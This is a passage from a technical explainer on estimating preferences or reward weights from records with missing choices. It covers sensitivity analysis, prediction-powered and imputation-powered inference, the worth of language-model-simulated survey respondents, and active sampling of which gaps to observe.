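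These tests hide only choices that were recorded, so they can't detect whether other choices are missing because of what the agent chose. If the agent took A in only 8 of the 40 missing choices, a model that gives A a probability of 0.70 would still pass. The tests also can't separate explanations that fit the recorded choices equally well, such as the two accounts of the office worker who often buys doughnuts.

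### Vary the assumptions

The observer can refit the record and impute the missing choices again under each plausible rationality assumption, as with the office worker's advance orders. Agreement between the refits is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all share a mistake, such as a wrong menu.

Selective recording needs a separate check. The observer assumes a ratio between the rates at which choices of A and B are recorded, subtracts the log of that ratio from the estimate, and repeats this with other ratios.

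| Recording rate of A relative to B | As among the 40 missing choices | Share of A | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.96 to 2.07 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 to 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.11 to 0.99 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.15 | −0.40 to 0.71 |
| 2.33 | 8 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 3.22 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.32 | −0.87 to 0.23 |

The conclusion that A is preferred holds until choices of A are 2.33 times as likely to be recorded as choices of B. At that ratio, the record would contain 84% of the choices of A and 36% of the choices of B. Sampling error makes the conclusion more fragile, since the interval includes zero once the ratio passes 1.34. The outer rows reproduce the worst-case bounds.

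Which ratio is correct depends on how the choices were recorded, and the observer has to learn that from a source other than the table.

### Correct the imputations with complete records

If the observer has the real choice for some cases, it can measure the average error of the imputations and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the estimate of an average as

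(1/N) Σ_j f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i − f(X_i)].

The first sum covers the N cases without a recorded choice, and the second covers the n cases with one. Y is 1 if the agent chose A and 0 otherwise, and f(X) is the predicted probability of A. Suppose a model predicts A in 80% of 10,000 unrecorded choices. In 200 recorded choices, it predicts A in 79%, but the agent chose A in 70%. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

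The correction works even if the model is badly biased, provided the two groups of cases come from the same population. Better predictions make the estimate more precise. When N is large and the predictions explain a fraction R² of the variance in the choices, n recorded choices give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) would without the predictions. An R² of 0.10 adds 11% to the effective sample, and 0.40 adds 67%. In the earlier example, where 90% of A choices and 20% of B choices leave a receipt, R² is 0.48. If receipts were visible for every choice, 60 recorded choices and a very large number of gaps would give about as much precision as 116 recorded choices alone.

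The same correction applies to a reward function, but it uses the slope of each choice's log-likelihood instead of the choice itself. The corrected estimate is the set of weights for which the average slope minus the measured error is zero.

Trajectories have gaps in different places, which the simple formula doesn't handle. Zhao and Candès (2025), in *Imputation-Powered Inference*, extend it to several patterns of gaps by minimizing

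L_complete + (1/R) Σ_r λ_r [L_r − L_masked,r].

L_complete is the average loss on complete records, for example the negative log-likelihood. L_r is the average loss on records with gap pattern r after imputation, and R is the number of patterns. To calculate L_masked,r, the observer hides the same items in the complete records, imputes them and computes the average loss again. If the imputation model makes the same mistakes both times, the mistakes cancel. The weights λ_r minimize the variance of the estimate, so a pattern that the model imputes badly gets little weight. *Towards Efficient Inference under Nonmonotone Missingness with General Imputation* (2025) notes that when gaps are completely random, such corrections average to zero for any independent imputation model, however poor.

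Zhao and Candès tested the method on US census data by estimating how income varies with schooling, adjusted for age. They took complete records and hid items in the same patterns as the missing items in incomplete records. Each of 1,000 trials had 2,000 complete records and 10 to 50 times as many incomplete ones. Their 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, compared with less than 20% when they treated the imputed values as real. The method was as precise as having two to four times as many complete records, with the higher figure coming from tuning the weights.

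The guarantee requires gaps that are completely random, which is hard to satisfy for trajectories. Suppose a receiver misses 10% of readings at random. A trip with 5 readings is complete 59% of the time, and a trip with 20 readings only 12% of the time. Short trips are therefore overrepresented among the complete ones, even though every reading was equally likely to be missing. The observer could correct for this by weighting each complete trip by one over its chance of being complete.

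When gaps are not completely random, Zhao and Candès aim only to describe the population with complete records. This requires a weaker condition, which they provide a test for: the average slope calculated from imputed values must be the same in the incomplete records as in complete records with the same items hidden. In a study of peanut allergies with 429 complete records out of 1,760, the test gave a p-value of 0.919 for one analysis and 0.002 for another, which is a reason not to trust the second. But the imputations depend only on the visible parts of each record, so the test can't detect whether missing choices differ from recorded ones in ways those parts don't show.

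In that case, no correction based on the existing record helps. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that when data are missing not at random, every method it compared is biased, including complete-case analysis. It also found that intervals were too narrow when the same data were used both to train the predictor and to correct it.

An observer who can recover a random sample of the missing choices doesn't need to know why they were missing. If the observer recovers 20 of the 40 missing choices and 10 of them are A, the estimated share of A among all 100 choices is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, with a standard error of 0.03.

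### Choices simulated by language models

Researchers increasingly fill in missing survey answers by describing a person to a language model and asking how that person would answer. The observer can't inspect the link between values and choices that the model learned in training, so comparing its answers with real ones matters even more.

Simulated answers are easy to produce, but using too many can give a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question to which 40% of people would say yes and a model that says yes 60% of the time. As simulated answers accumulate, the interval narrows around 60%, and after about 18 answers it no longer contains 40%. To prevent this, they take similar questions with known human answers and choose the largest number of simulated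 answers for which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all of those questions. After allowing for the extra width they build into the intervals, they found that GPT-4o's answers to opinion questions were worth those of about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, each of the eight models they tested was worth about 20 students or fewer.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a simulator as worth r respondents if its predictions have the same average squared error as random samples of r people. Combining real and simulated answers by counting the simulator's prediction as r extra people then makes a survey of n people worth n + r. They tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys and found values of r from 6 to 23. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training, r ranged from 7 to 49.

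Suppose 42 of 60 people choose A, and a simulator worth 23 people predicts 60%. The combined estimate is

(60 × 0.70 + 23 × 0.60)/83 = 0.67,

and it is worth 83 people. If the observer instead generates 1,000 simulated answers and counts them all as real, the estimate falls to 0.61. By the same formulas it is then worth only about 26 people, fewer than the 60 the observer started with.

Using several models adds little because they make similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as answers from 25 people. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is not a useful check. Adding real answers to other questions to the prompt helped much more. On a set of weekly polls, the best model alone was as informative as answers from 31 people. This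 rose to 38 people when the prompt included the results of three other questions from the same survey, and to 50 when it included results from half the survey. These are averages, and Bang and colleagues found that the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

A fixed gain of 23 people matters in a survey of 60 but hardly at all in a survey of 5,000. The prediction-powered correction is more useful for large surveys because its gain grows with the sample. Wei and Zhu applied it to 83 outcomes from two American surveys, using census data to supply the cases without answers. For estimates of averages, conventional prediction models raised the effective sample size by 7 to 12%, and language models raised it by less.

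To infer a reward, an observer has to know how people trade one feature against another, not just how they choose on average. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by repeating six published experiments in which people chose between options that differed in several features. The models closely matched how often people chose options with each feature. They often got the direction of a feature's effect right but frequently got its size wrong, and none matched individual choices well. The estimates often varied more between models than sampling error would explain. More recent models may do better, but an observer who used these five to fill in missing choices could infer reward weights with the correct signs but the wrong sizes.

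Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, show how to correct simulated choices before estimating the weights in a Boltzmann-type model. Suppose the language model picks A in 80% of cases, and the person would agree with its pick 90% of the time, whichever option it is. People then choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Pooling ten simulated choices with each real one would give an estimate of about 0.79, and collecting more data in the same ratio would not correct it. The correction uses cases where both simulated and real choices are available to estimate how the two are related. In this example, it would count each simulated A as 0.9 of an A and each simulated B as 0.1 of an A, which gives 0.74. In a study of vaccine preferences, this reduced the number of human answers needed by 25 to 80%. The method relies on a correct model of how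 simulated and real choices are related.

### Which missing choice to observe next

When observing a missing choice is costly, a random sample of the gaps is safe but wasteful. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose observing more of the choices about which the model is uncertain. To keep the estimate unbiased, the observer divides each correction by the probability π_i of observing that choice:

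(1/N) Σ_i [f_i + (ξ_i/π_i)(Y_i − f_i)],

where f_i is the predicted probability of A and ξ_i is 1 if the observer looked and 0 if not.

In the receipts example, about 28 of the 40 gaps have a receipt, and A has a probability of 0.91 in each of them. In the other 12, A has a probability of 0.23. If the observer can make 10 observations and sets π_i in proportion to the standard deviation of each choice, it should observe each gap without a receipt with probability 0.32 and each gap with a receipt with probability 0.22.

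This can go badly wrong if the model is too confident. If it gave one choice of A a probability of 0.999, the observer would look at that gap with a probability of only about 0.025. Should the choice turn out to be B, the correction would subtract about 40 As, as many as there are gaps. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) limits the damage by mixing in uniform sampling:

π_i = τ n_b V_i / Σ_j V_j + (1 − τ) n_b / N.

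Here n_b is the number of observations the observer can make, V_i measures the uncertainty about choice i, and τ sets the mix. With τ at one half, the same surprise would subtract about 7 As. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and chooses the mix accordingly.

If the gaps involve different kinds of choice, the observer also has to divide the budget between them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that the best number of observations for each kind is proportional to

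√(w A / c),

where w is its importance, c is the cost of one observation, and A is the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. A kind of choice with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many observations. They predicted A for new questions from past surveys. In two datasets, the resulting allocation, combined with the correction, cut the mean squared error by about 11% compared with asking the same number of people every question and ignoring the model. Most of the gain came from the allocation. The best weight on the language model's predictions was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in the other.

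These rules are designed to estimate averages or weights within a chosen model. An observer who is unsure of the rationality assumption should instead look for missing choices on which the candidate explanations disagree. For the office worker, those are the advance orders. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the true explanation by only about 1.07 on average, so recovering all 40 missing orders would typically make that explanation about 14 times as likely as its rival.
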